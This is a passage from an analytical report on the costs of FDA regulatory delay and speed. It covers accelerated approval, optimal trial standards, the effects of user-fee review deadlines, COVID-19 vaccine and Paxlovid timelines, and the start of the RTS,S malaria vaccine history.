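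In December 2022 Congress sped up the withdrawal of approvals and required the FDA to set the terms of a confirming trial before granting approval. It also let the agency insist that the trial be under way by then. The FDA explained in draft guidance in January 2025 that "under way" would normally mean the company had begun enrolling patients and had a realistic completion date. The reform did not end the arguments that Aduhelm began. In October 2025 Schiller was still asking the agency to publish clear procedures for choosing surrogates and settling disagreements among its own staff.

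### A standard of proof that varies with the disease

Accelerated approval changes what a trial measures. Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the FDA's descriptions of its faster routes to suggest that it also changes how sure the agency must be of the result. Their model calculates how sure it should be for each disease by minimising the expected harm:

expected harm = ½ × (α × N × c₁ + n × c₁) + ½ × (β × N × c₂ + n × γ × N × c₂)

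The first bracket is the harm if the drug is useless and has side effects, and the second is the harm if it works. The ½ in front of each gives the two possibilities equal odds. N is the number of people with the disease, n the number of patients in each half of the trial, α the chance of approving a useless drug and β the chance of rejecting a good one. The harm per patient is c₁ for a useless drug and c₂ for going without a good one. The last term is the harm from delay, since a larger trial takes longer. They set γ at 0.00004, so adding 1,000 patients to each half of the trial adds harm equal to 4% of the harm of rejecting a good drug outright.

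They set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, using data on injuries from medical treatment. For c₂ they added a disease's yearly deaths to the years its sufferers lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divided the sum by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer.

The model then sets the pass mark for a trial. With 1,027 patients in each group, a pancreatic cancer drug that works as well as assumed would beat placebo by 2.8 standard errors on average, and a useless one by zero. If approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one did equal harm, the pass mark would be halfway, at 1.4. But rejecting a good drug does about ten times as much harm, which lowers the pass mark to 0.6. A useless drug has a 27.9% chance of scoring that high by luck, compared with 2.5% for the conventional pass mark of 1.96.

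| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
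| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The result for HIV is close to the FDA's usual standard because the data come from 2010, when most American patients had effective drugs. In 1987 AIDS would have been closer in severity to cirrhosis or pancreatic cancer. The model therefore supports the activists' case for a looser standard then and the Treatment Action Group's case for a stricter one as treatment improved, although AZT would have met either standard.

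In the 2019 version, with Leah Isakov as a third author, Montazerhodjat and Lo put the optimal chance of approving a useless drug at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. The pancreatic cancer figure is much more sensitive to the assumed odds that a drug works. Raising those odds from 50% to 60% increases it to 51.2%, and lowering them to 40% reduces it to about 17% under the same formulas. The model also leaves out what happens after approval, when a useless drug can displace a better one and make the next trial harder to run, which worried Gonsalves.

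Some patients have used the model to argue for much more than it supports. Jake Seliger, who had tongue cancer, and his wife Bess Stillman cite it in *Terminal Patients Need Better Access to Drugs and Clinical Trial Information*, which asks Congress to require the FDA to let companies sell treatments for fatal diseases after initial safety studies. Seliger had to join a trial to get the drug that halted his tumours for a time, and he died before his daughter was born in October 2024. But under the model, even a drug for pancreatic cancer needs a trial of more than 2,000 patients, because Montazerhodjat and Lo assume a small benefit. A trial of a drug four times as effective would give the same certainty with about 130 patients, and Seliger believed his was far better than the standard treatment.

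## User fees and review deadlines at the FDA

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency promised to decide most of them by a deadline. The act is the closest thing to an experiment on review time, because the FDA kept the same legal standard of safety and efficacy but gained staff and deadlines. Faster reviews should have saved lives if the old waits had been causing deaths, and should have let more dangerous drugs reach patients if the longer reviews had been catching them.

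The effect of the user-fee law is hard to isolate, partly because the FDA introduced accelerated approval in the same year, which changed the evidence it accepted for some drugs. No recent drugs went through the old system, so researchers have to compare drugs from before and after the law, or fast reviews with slow ones, and the drugs that get fast reviews differ from the rest.

### How the fees changed the wait

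According to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), Congress meant the fees to add to the FDA's public funding, not replace it, so that the agency could hire more reviewers. By 2006 companies were paying $220 million of the FDA drug centre's $518 million budget, according to the National Academies. The Academies found that the centre had used its additional staff largely to shorten reviews. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that in the early years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring side effects. The agency approved 28 new drugs in 1995, 53 in 1996 and 39 in 1997, which suggests it was clearing a backlog.

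The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The decision can be a letter listing problems the company must fix before applying again, so total review times are longer than the deadlines suggest. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives an average of 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The median, which a few very slow cases barely affect, fell from 26.6 months before the fees to 9.9 months in 2012–2022.

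The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the current median time to approval at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. Because the deadline for a wholly new drug now runs from the end of a 60-day check of the application, these medians are exactly the time allowed.

The Chamber, a business lobby, also claims that 70% of new medicines were first approved abroad in 1992 and that about 70% are now first approved in the United States. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012), an independent study, supports the second figure. It found that the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days in 2001–2010, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Of the 190 drugs that both agencies approved, the FDA approved 121 (64%) first. The two-month difference in review time can't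 explain all of that lead. Companies also choose where to apply first, and American prices give them a good reason to start there.

### What earlier access was worth

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, made the best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of faster review against the harm from unsafe drugs. They used data on each drug's sales and FDA review time to estimate how much more the drug was worth to its maker and buyers because it reached the market sooner.

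The makers' gain was easier to estimate, because it comes from the extra sales an earlier launch brings while the patent still protects the drug. Philipson and colleagues put it at $7–11 billion. Patients' gain depends on what companies can charge during the patent. If a company could charge every buyer the most they would pay, patients would gain nothing until the patent expired and prices fell. If it has to set a single price, buyers who would have paid more gain during the patent as well. Depending on this assumption, patients gained $7–20 billion, for a combined total of $14–31 billion.

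Philipson and colleagues then converted the money into "the equivalent of" 140,000 to 310,000 life-years by dividing it by $100,000 per life-year. People who quote the result as lives saved by faster approval usually miss that nobody counted patients who lived longer. The total includes painkillers and allergy pills at their market value, and between a third and a half of it is company profit. Counting only what patients gained gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years. At $300,000 per life-year, a value Philipson and colleagues also used, the full range falls to about 47,000 to 103,000. The method also assumes, as Peltzman did, that sales show what a drug is worth.

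To estimate the harm, they looked at the nine drugs that companies submitted under the first two terms of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. They assumed that none would have been sold without the law and that no patient had benefited from them. This gave at most 56,000 life-years lost, which they called an extreme upper bound. On those figures, the law's benefits would far outweigh even that much harm.

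But Philipson's team took their injury counts from the FDA's database of adverse events, which contains only what doctors, patients and companies choose to report. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of such reporting schemes and found that typically 94% of side effects went unreported. For Vioxx, Philipson's team used the database to estimate 1,349 deaths at 16.2 lost years each, or about 22,000 life-years. David Graham's estimates from insurance records imply 24,000 to 38,000 deaths, or roughly 390,000 to 620,000 life-years. Even his lowest estimate, 28,000 extra cases of heart disease, implies about 7,600 deaths and 120,000 life-years, more than twice the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs.

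Vioxx might have reached the market without the law, so it doesn't follow that the law did more harm than good. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999 after a six-month review. If the review had lasted 26.6 months, Merck would have started selling Vioxx in early 2001. If Merck had still withdrawn it in September 2004, Americans would have taken it for about 44 months instead of 64, and about a third of the harm, between 40,000 and 200,000 life-years, would not have happened. The slower review would also have ended after Merck published the naproxen trial, which raised the question of heart attacks. The FDA might then have refused to approve the drug or demanded a strong warning, which would have prevented more of the harm.

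The law's gain of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years probably still exceeds this loss, but by a much smaller margin than the published figures suggest. With a low estimate of the gain and a high estimate of the Vioxx deaths, the harm from that one drug exceeds the law's benefit. These calculations are rough and use the gross toll of Vioxx, which is probably higher than the net toll.

### Approvals just before the deadline

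In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn first compared the timing of approvals before and after 1992, using new drugs that the FDA had approved since 1950. Once the FDA had review deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them.

In the same study, drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had more problems later than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a company would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, so if 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of these would be. Few drugs are withdrawn, so this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of the FDA later adding a boxed warning, its strongest, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds of a company discontinuing at least one dosage form were 3.3 times as high.

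FDA staff replied in the same journal a few months later. They had checked the study against the agency's records, reported errors in the data and said they could not reproduce the result. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data, reran the analysis and maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. The original odds ratios are therefore out of date, though people still quote them.

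In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion. The bunching is well established, and the Chamber's medians are consistent with it. The link to later harm held up after one correction and in one larger study, but both studies came from the same group.

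Drugs approved just before the deadline could be riskier even if nobody hurried, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and spend all the time they have on doubtful ones. Drugs approved after the deadline are a useful check on this, because they were presumably hard cases too. According to KFF Health News's summary of the 2008 study, the last-minute drugs had more safety problems than those the FDA took additional time over. That suggests rushing, although companies may also use the extra months to fix whatever worried the reviewers.

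The study doesn't show that quick reviews are dangerous, since a drug approved a month before its deadline has had a longer review than one approved four months before. If Carpenter is right, the danger comes from having to decide by a fixed date, and an agency with more reviewers could be both faster and safer.

### Faster reviews and side effects

*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) tested whether drugs approved by the FDA between 1990 and 2001 had more reports of serious side effects if they were reviewed faster. A quickly reviewed drug may collect more reports because more people take it or because its patients are sicker, so the economist Mary Olson adjusted for the number of users, their age and sex, the conditions they had, how novel the drug was and whether it had first gone on sale abroad. Drugs with faster reviews still had more reports of serious reactions, and her estimates included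 an 11% increase in reported deaths. Once she had accounted for review speed, the fees themselves made little difference, which counts against the suspicion that the FDA became lenient because companies were paying it.

In a 2002 article for the Cato Institute's magazine, Olson credited user fees with making reviews 50% faster and getting important medicines to American patients sooner.

Her result depends on the same database that made Philipson's bound too low, but underreporting matters less here because she compared drugs with one another and did not need the total number of injuries. It would bias her comparison only if doctors reported a larger share of the reactions to quickly reviewed drugs, which could happen because doctors report more about drugs that are new and in the news. Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient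 Safety?*, used similar reports and found no significant link between review time and serious reactions. Berndt and colleagues found in 2005 that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety was about the same before and after the fees began.

Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014) found a difference when they counted boxed warnings as well as withdrawals. Within sixteen years of approval, 26.7% of drugs approved after the 1992 law had received one or the other, against 21.2% of drugs approved before it. Sidney Wolfe, who led Public Citizen's work on drugs, publicised the study in the *BMJ* (Wolfe 2014) and blamed faster reviews for the increase. But the FDA has also become more willing to issue boxed warnings, so some of the increase could reflect better monitoring rather than more dangerous drugs.

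Faster review probably caused somewhat more harm, but nobody has found an increase large enough to cancel its overall benefit. Vioxx is the only drug known to have come close to doing so. Grabowski and Wang's disagreement with Olson remains unresolved.

### Cuts, vouchers and the single trial

The FDA used the fees to build up its staff, but it lost about 3,500 employees in early 2025 in cuts led by Elon Musk's government efficiency team (BioSpace, *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*). At least ten people ran its two main review centres between the start of 2025 and May 2026, when Commissioner Marty Makary left. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). That month the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, Heidi Overton, and some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest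 of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

The FDA now has fewer staff but the same deadlines, which partly reverses the 1992 experiment. If the extra reviewers produced the earlier speed-up, reviews should now slow down, but there seems to be no published measurement of this yet. The available evidence is a handful of cases. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that the FDA let its August 2026 decision date for Replimune's skin cancer treatment pass without comment. In November the agency told Savara that it would miss its date for a drug against a rare lung disease that has no approved treatment, and it set no new one. BioSpace's *FDA will miss rare decision deadline for Savara candidate after three-month delay* quotes analysts who suspected "bandwidth issues" but noted that missed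 dates are rare.

Review times also leave out harmful delays that occur before a company applies for approval. In November 2025 the FDA gave uniQure guidance on its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Seven months later, in June 2026, new managers at the agency contradicted that guidance, which allowed the company to apply.

In June 2025, while the agency was losing staff, Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision on selected products that served national priorities one to two months after a complete application. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) gives the standard review time as 10 to 12 months. Most people with advanced pancreatic cancer die within a year of diagnosis, so the months saved on a drug like Revolution Medicines' Rasonque, one of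 those approved with a voucher, could allow it to reach patients who would otherwise never have received it.

A council of political appointees oversaw these reviews. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as RAPS's *DIA* reported. In November 2026 Reuters reported that the agency had quietly shelved the programme. BioSpace relays in *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* that 22 drugs had received vouchers and the FDA had approved 12 of them, but that it had issued no new vouchers since Makary left. The FDA says the work continues. Twelve drugs are too few to reveal an increase in safety problems, and the oldest have been on sale for little more than a year, whereas Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it.

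The most important change was to the standard of proof, which the fee law had not altered. In February 2026 the FDA announced that its "default requirement" for approval would be one clinical trial instead of two. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. The agency had long accepted one trial for many cancers and rare diseases, so the change matters most for common conditions. Companies often run their two large trials at the same time, so dropping one may reduce costs more than it shortens development.

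Montazerhodjat and Lo's model supports the policy more than critics might expect. Even its strictest recommended standard allows a 1.2% chance of approving a useless drug, about 19 times the chance with two trials. But the model is also evidence against any single default, because the recommended standard varies with the disease.

The policy is weakest in what happens after approval. Relying on one study makes errors more common, although FDA officials are right that "erroneous conclusions may be reached even with two, three, or four studies". Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard warned that less testing before approval would put more pressure on the studies that companies do afterwards. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found hundreds of those studies behind schedule. One concerns Tavneos, which treats a set of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it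 in 2021 over the objections of agency experts, who complained, among other things, that there was too little safety data. The agency required a further study of 300 patients, but the manufacturer had enrolled only 21 by the autumn of 2025. The FDA has identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

The fee law expires on 30 September 2027, and the FDA has to send Congress its proposal for the next five years by 15 January, according to Mondaq's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). If Congress lets the law lapse, the FDA will lose the fees that pay many of its reviewers. The draft proposal keeps the deadlines and provides for an outside assessment of the FDA's first-round reviews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants this assessment because it thinks the agency turns down too many applications that it later approves, often over problems at a factory when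 the clinical data are strong. The FDA could extend a deadline once in these cases, after inspecting the factory and meeting the company, according to Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The extension would relieve some of the pressure that Carpenter found before deadlines, but it would not apply when a reviewer needs another month to consider a drug's side effects.

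## COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in 2020 and 2021

The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after Pfizer applied, instead of the usual six to ten months. It used an emergency power that lets it allow an unapproved product when the benefits probably outweigh the risks. More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of the disease in December 2020, so critics argued that even three weeks was too long. Claims about delay are easiest to check in this case because the dates are well documented and the deaths were recorded daily.

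### Eleven months, stage by stage

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in the second week of January 2020. On 13 January the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine, which uses messenger RNA to make the body's own cells produce a protein from the virus. Mulligan, whose work on generic drugs appears above, records that Moderna had made its first batch for human testing by 7 February. In March the government's leading infectious disease official, Anthony Fauci, told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. Moderna's took 340 days:

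| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design, manufacture and preparation for the first trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials of safety and dose | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to the first efficacy result | 27 July to 16 November | 112 |
| Wait between the result and the application | 16 to 30 November | 14 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

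Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first result on 9 November 2020, applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December. For both vaccines, the period from first result to authorisation lasted 32 days, about a tenth of the total time.

No change in FDA rules would have saved much time in the laboratory. The early trials were the longest stage, and companies could have shortened it by starting large safety trials before they had finished the small ones. That would have cost a lot of money and exposed thousands of people to a product about which little was known. The government did take the financial risk on manufacturing through Operation Warp Speed, a $20 billion programme that paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

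The large trials ended when enough participants had caught the virus. Pfizer had planned a first analysis at 32 cases but dropped that plan after talks with the FDA, and it had 94 cases by the time it analysed the data. In October the FDA also told companies that it wanted at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half the participants. Most of this wait overlapped with the trial, so it hardly shows in the table.

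The journalist Brendan Borrell, who wrote a book about the vaccine race, examined these decisions in *The Atlantic*. Hot Air's *How many Americans died because the FDA delayed the COVID vaccines?* (2022) reprints part of his article. Borrell thought the safety requirement had slowed the rollout by two to three weeks at most. Without it, Pfizer could have applied before the presidential election on 3 November, and vaccinations might have begun in the third week of that month. He doubted that the FDA could have cut more than another week from its review, about the lead that British regulators had. Together, the two changes would have saved three to four weeks.

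### What a few weeks cost

The economist Garett Jones claimed that releasing a vaccine a few weeks earlier would probably have saved at least 100,000 American lives, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022). Borrell replied that the figure was based on a delay of six to eight weeks, with vaccinations beginning by the end of October.

Ceonzo's student newspaper article, *The FDA's Invisible Graveyard During the Pandemic*, reports a much lower estimate, that an earlier rollout in nursing homes alone would have saved 6,000 to 10,000 lives. Claus Kadelka, a mathematician at Iowa State University, gave this estimate to Borrell for the *Atlantic* article. It is one expert's answer to a reporter's question, but it is easy to check roughly. About 5,000 nursing home residents were dying each week in early December, or 10,000 to 15,000 over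 two to three weeks. Kadelka's range implies that vaccination would have prevented about two-thirds of those deaths.

Early data on infections suggest a smaller effect. LTCcovid's *Emerging evidence on reduction in COVID-19 infections in nursing homes* (2021) describes a comparison of 797 American homes that had held a first vaccination clinic with 1,709 in the same counties that had not. Three weeks later, new cases among residents had fallen by 45% in the first group and 21% in the second. Much of the fall would therefore have happened without the clinics, which lowered cases by about 30%. This was after a single dose, though, and the vaccines were better at preventing deaths than infections.

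Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, had proposed giving nursing home residents the option of vaccination before the trials finished, under the "compassionate use" rules that let patients take unproven drugs. Neither company ran such a programme. Tabarrok and Markus Bjoerkheim estimated that the plan would have prevented about 40,000 deaths, or 26% of all COVID-19 deaths in nursing homes (*The Birx Plan for Early Vaccination of the Nursing Homes*, Marginal Revolution, 2022). They also estimated that finishing the trials five weeks sooner would have saved 14,000 residents. That is 2,800 a week, close to the 3,000 or so that Kadelka's figure implies.

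The estimate of 40,000 lives saved depends on hindsight. In the autumn of 2020 nobody knew that the vaccines worked, and the trials had enrolled few people as frail as nursing home residents. If officials had given the vaccines an even chance of success, they should have expected to save half as many people, minus any people a bad vaccine harmed. The estimate also depends on supply. Tabarrok writes that there was more than enough vaccine for every resident, but two doses each for 1.4 million people is 2.8 million doses. At the end of September, Pfizer's chief executive expected to have only hundreds of thousands of doses ready in October and a few million in November, and production then fell behind that schedule.

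Estimates for the whole population are larger because most of the people who died lived elsewhere. Simulations fitted to the American epidemic suggest that starting vaccinations 30 days earlier would have prevented about 53,000 deaths by July 2021, and starting 90 days earlier about 130,000. If 10% fewer people had accepted an earlier vaccine, the 30-day figure would fall to 40,000. Jones's figure of 100,000 is therefore close for a two-month delay, but he was wrong about how much of the delay the FDA had caused.

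These simulations also show a weakness in the formula for deaths from delay, which assumes that the same number of people are at risk each year. An epidemic comes in waves, so a vaccine that arrives just before a wave saves many more people than one that arrives just after. The gain from starting 90 days earlier also falls from 130,000 lives to about 65,000 when the simulations run to January 2022, because people vaccinated earlier lose their protection earlier.

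### Mulligan's estimate in dollars

Mulligan calculated what a six-month delay in the vaccines would cost the United States. His simpler method holds people's behaviour fixed and counts only deaths:

half a year × 500,000 deaths a year × 90% effectiveness × $2.1 million per death = $0.47 trillion

He valued each life lost at $2.1 million, far below the usual value of a statistical life, because most of those who died were old or already ill. He reached this figure by scaling down the $9.8 million value for an average American according to the years of healthy life lost. People who died of COVID-19 lost an average of 4.1 healthy years, after discounting, compared with 19.1 remaining for the general population.

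But people waiting for a vaccine avoided infection in other ways, such as closing schools. Mulligan's second method adds the value of the activity they gave up. He had estimated elsewhere that shutting down all non-essential activity would cost $4.3 trillion over six months and reduce private production by 25.4%. If the lack of a vaccine reduced production by 3%, the cost would be 3/25.4 of $4.3 trillion, or $0.51 trillion. He then added the cost of the deaths. Because vaccinated people go out more, he assumed that the vaccine would cut total deaths by a third to two-thirds rather than by 90%. The total ranges from $0.68 trillion, with a 3% loss of production, to $2.05 trillion, with a 10% loss. Most of the total is the cost of avoiding infection.

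That larger total may be an accurate estimate of the economic loss, but regulators were not responsible for all of it. Mulligan thinks people and institutions took more precautions than the risk justified, especially in closing schools. He argues that regulators still have to allow for how people will actually behave while they wait.

Mulligan assumed the six-month delay rather than measuring it, and he invites readers to rescale it. To bring authorisation forward by six months, the FDA would have had to act in June 2020, before the large trials began. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarises the paper as finding that the approval process "still had opportunity costs of about a trillion dollars" for a half-year delay, without explaining that the half-year is hypothetical. For Borrell's delay of two to three weeks, the first method gives $36–55 billion and 17,000 to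 26,000 deaths, and the second gives roughly $50–240 billion.

### Trials that infect volunteers

In March 2020 the philosopher Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed replacing the large efficacy trials with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people in its trial and then waited for some of them to catch the virus in ordinary life. In a challenge trial, researchers would take about eight weeks to give perhaps a hundred young, healthy people a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, and then expose all of them to the virus.

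About one in 10,000 people infected at the age of 25 died of COVID-19, so a trial that infected 100 volunteers of that age would have had roughly a 1% chance of killing one of them. This low risk weakens the ethical objection to infecting volunteers, provided that they understand the risk. However, there was no reliable treatment for serious illness, and the long-term effects of infection were unknown. The main scientific drawback is that a trial in young volunteers can't show whether a vaccine protects old people, who accounted for most deaths.

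Challenge trials might have allowed the FDA to authorise a vaccine in September, three months early. Companies would still have needed thousands of people to test safety, but if they had begun those safety trials at the earliest practical date, they could have met the agency's two-month rule by late August. The simulated 130,000 lives correspond roughly to that schedule. But the schedule also requires proof of efficacy by September, and making a safe, standardised dose of the virus takes months. Researchers in Britain, with £33.6 million from the government, did not infect their first volunteer until March 2021, when more than 20 million people there had already had a vaccine.

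An early modelling study by Donald Berry and colleagues, including Lo and Isakov, found that a challenge trial could prevent about 8,000 more American deaths than the next best trial design, but only if researchers set it up quickly or the virus was spreading slowly. Otherwise an ordinary trial with frequent early looks at the data did better. In the autumn of 2020 the virus spread fast, and the ordinary trials finished sooner than the model had predicted. Challenge trials might save much more time in a future epidemic if regulators agreed the rules and laboratories prepared the methods beforehand.

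### Scarce doses and slow clinics

Authorisation, limited supply and slow administration of doses all delayed vaccination. Supply took about four months to catch up with demand, and many doses sat unused in the first weeks. By the end of December 2020 manufacturers had distributed at least 14 million doses, but Americans had received about three million. Leana Wen, a former health commissioner of Baltimore, questioned in Time the point of increasing supply when clinics could not give out the doses they had.

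Mulligan answers, much as Kazman did for misoprostol, that an earlier authorisation would have moved every later stage forward too, including the confusion. This is convincing for the clinics, which had to learn by doing, but less so for the factories, whose output depended on when they had installed equipment and obtained materials. An earlier rollout would have started smaller, with three weeks less production in stock, but it would still have saved lives, since a person vaccinated in November is protected through December.

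Officials could have used the early doses better without any change in drug approval. At first the government held back half of each shipment for second doses. Modelling by Joshua Salomon and colleagues, described in Stanford's *An Alternative Dose Distribution Of Tight COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, found that holding back fewer would protect more people sooner, while most would still get their second dose on time. The Commonwealth Fund's *Deaths and Hospitalizations Averted by Rapid US Vaccination Rollout* estimated that there would have been 26 million more cases without vaccines, and nearly 22 million more if vaccination had gone at half the pace. By that estimate, halving the pace would have lost about 85% of the reduction in cases, but a smaller share of the reduction in deaths.

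The FDA could have increased supply by authorising the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Britain had been using since early January 2021. Pipes (2021) called the agency's insistence on data from an American trial "indefensible" when thousands were dying every day. That complaint was reasonable in February, while doses were short. But in March, European regulators began investigating rare and sometimes fatal blood clots in people who had received the vaccine, and by late spring Americans had enough of the other vaccines. The United States never authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine and gave its doses away.

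The harm from delayed booster doses is also hard to divide between regulators' decisions and the public's. Northwestern's *New study suggests more U.S. lives could have been saved* (2023) reports that 29,000 more vaccinated Americans would have survived to the end of June 2022 with earlier boosters. The calculation assumes Americans would also have taken boosters as quickly and as widely as Israelis did. Much of the gap between the two countries was due to muddled public messages that left older people unsure whether they needed a booster.

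### The wait for Paxlovid

The delay for Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid looks worse. On 5 November 2021 Pfizer announced that the drug had cut hospital admissions and deaths by 89% in high-risk patients, and the company stopped enrolling people because the result was so clear. The FDA authorised the drug on 22 December, almost seven weeks later. Pfizer used the first 11 days to prepare its application.

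Ceonzo concluded that the delay probably caused thousands of deaths, given that 65,000 courses were available, but this estimate is too high. In the interim results, seven of 385 patients on placebo died (1.8%), and none of the 389 on the drug did. At that rate, the 65,000 courses would have saved about 1,200 people, even if all of them had gone to similar patients within days of their first symptoms. The death rate on placebo in the full trial was about 1.1%, which reduces the estimate to about 700.

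The real loss was probably smaller still, because doctors used the courses in the winter wave that followed, when the drug was scarce. A course taken in early December would have been missing in January. Delaying a scarce treatment causes deaths only to the extent that some of the stock would otherwise have gone unused. Some did go unused in early 2022, so the delay still caused some deaths.

### Public trust and the Johnson & Johnson pause

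Officials defended the safety follow-up partly by arguing that people would refuse a vaccine that seemed rushed. Reason's *The Pandemic Could Have Been Over Much Sooner* called this at best "a political judgment based on little evidence". The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans would probably or definitely take a vaccine in September 2020, and 60% in November, after the FDA had set out its requirements. But Pfizer and Moderna had also announced striking results by then, so the surveys can't show whether the requirements or the results did more to raise willingness. In the first months of vaccination, when demand far exceeded supply, some people's reluctance would have done little harm.

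The follow-up did not detect the vaccines' most important side effect, myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. It affected about one in 10,000 boys aged 16 and 17 after the second Pfizer dose, too rare for a trial of 44,000 people of all ages to reveal. *Manufacturing a scandal*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes it as usually mild and occasionally fatal. In November 2025 Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's chief vaccine regulator, told staff that the vaccines had killed at least ten children, and proposed stricter approval rules. CIDRAP disputes his reading of the evidence. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* objects that even if Prasad were right, he would have to compare those deaths with the deaths of people waiting for a vaccine.

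A different argument about trust concerned full approval, which the vaccines still lacked in mid-2021. Said (2021), in *The FDA is 5X too worried about long term credibility*, estimated that full approval that year would add 38 million person-years of vaccination, even after allowing for the risk to the FDA's reputation. He assumed that vaccination would prevent 0.2% of unvaccinated people from dying each year, which implies nearly 80,000 deaths prevented. The FDA fully approved Pfizer's vaccine on 23 August, a month after he wrote. First doses appear to have risen only briefly afterwards, so he probably overestimated how many people were waiting for full approval.

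On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women developed rare blood clots and one of them died. Americans had already received about 6.8 million doses. The vaccine was 66% effective against moderate to severe disease in its trial. It needed only one dose and ordinary refrigeration, which made it valuable for people whom clinics found hard to reach, as The Atlantic's *The J&J rescue mission starts with a choice* (2021) explained. The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

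Total vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million a day in the same week and fell below two million by late May. The timing is weak evidence for some commentators' claim that the pause caused the decline, because supply was overtaking demand in many states by then and the most eager people had already had their doses. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also accounted for less than 4% of all doses given. The pause clearly damaged confidence in that vaccine. In a survey by the health research organisation KFF later in April, 46% of adults were confident that it was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and Moderna's.

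The pause was also meant to let the agencies warn doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make these ones worse. A warning alone might have been enough. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed nine deaths from the clots. At Said's rate of 0.2% a year, the pause would have caused as many deaths if it had deterred 4,500 people from getting any COVID-19 vaccine for a year. Nobody knows whether it did, and the women most at risk from the clots were young, so the virus was less dangerous to them than his average implies.

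## The malaria vaccine pilots, 2015 to 2021

In October 2015, advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) chose to delay general use of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, because they wanted to know more about it before most African children received it. WHO recommended general use six years later, a far longer delay than the ten-day pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations. The advisers' questions have now been answered, so the harm from the delay can be compared with what was learned.

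### The vaccine and its trial

Malaria killed about 438,000 people in 2015, most of them African children under five, according to WHO's *Malaria vaccine* (2016). GSK's malaria vaccine, RTS,S, joins part of a protein from the parasite's surface to a protein from the hepatitis B virus. The joined proteins form virus-like particles, which should strengthen the immune response. The vaccine protected six of seven volunteers in a small experiment in 1997, but the large trial did not begin until 2009. Works in Progress' *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* attributes much of that gap to a lack of money. The families who needed the vaccine could not pay for it, and GSK would continue only if the researchers found outside funding.

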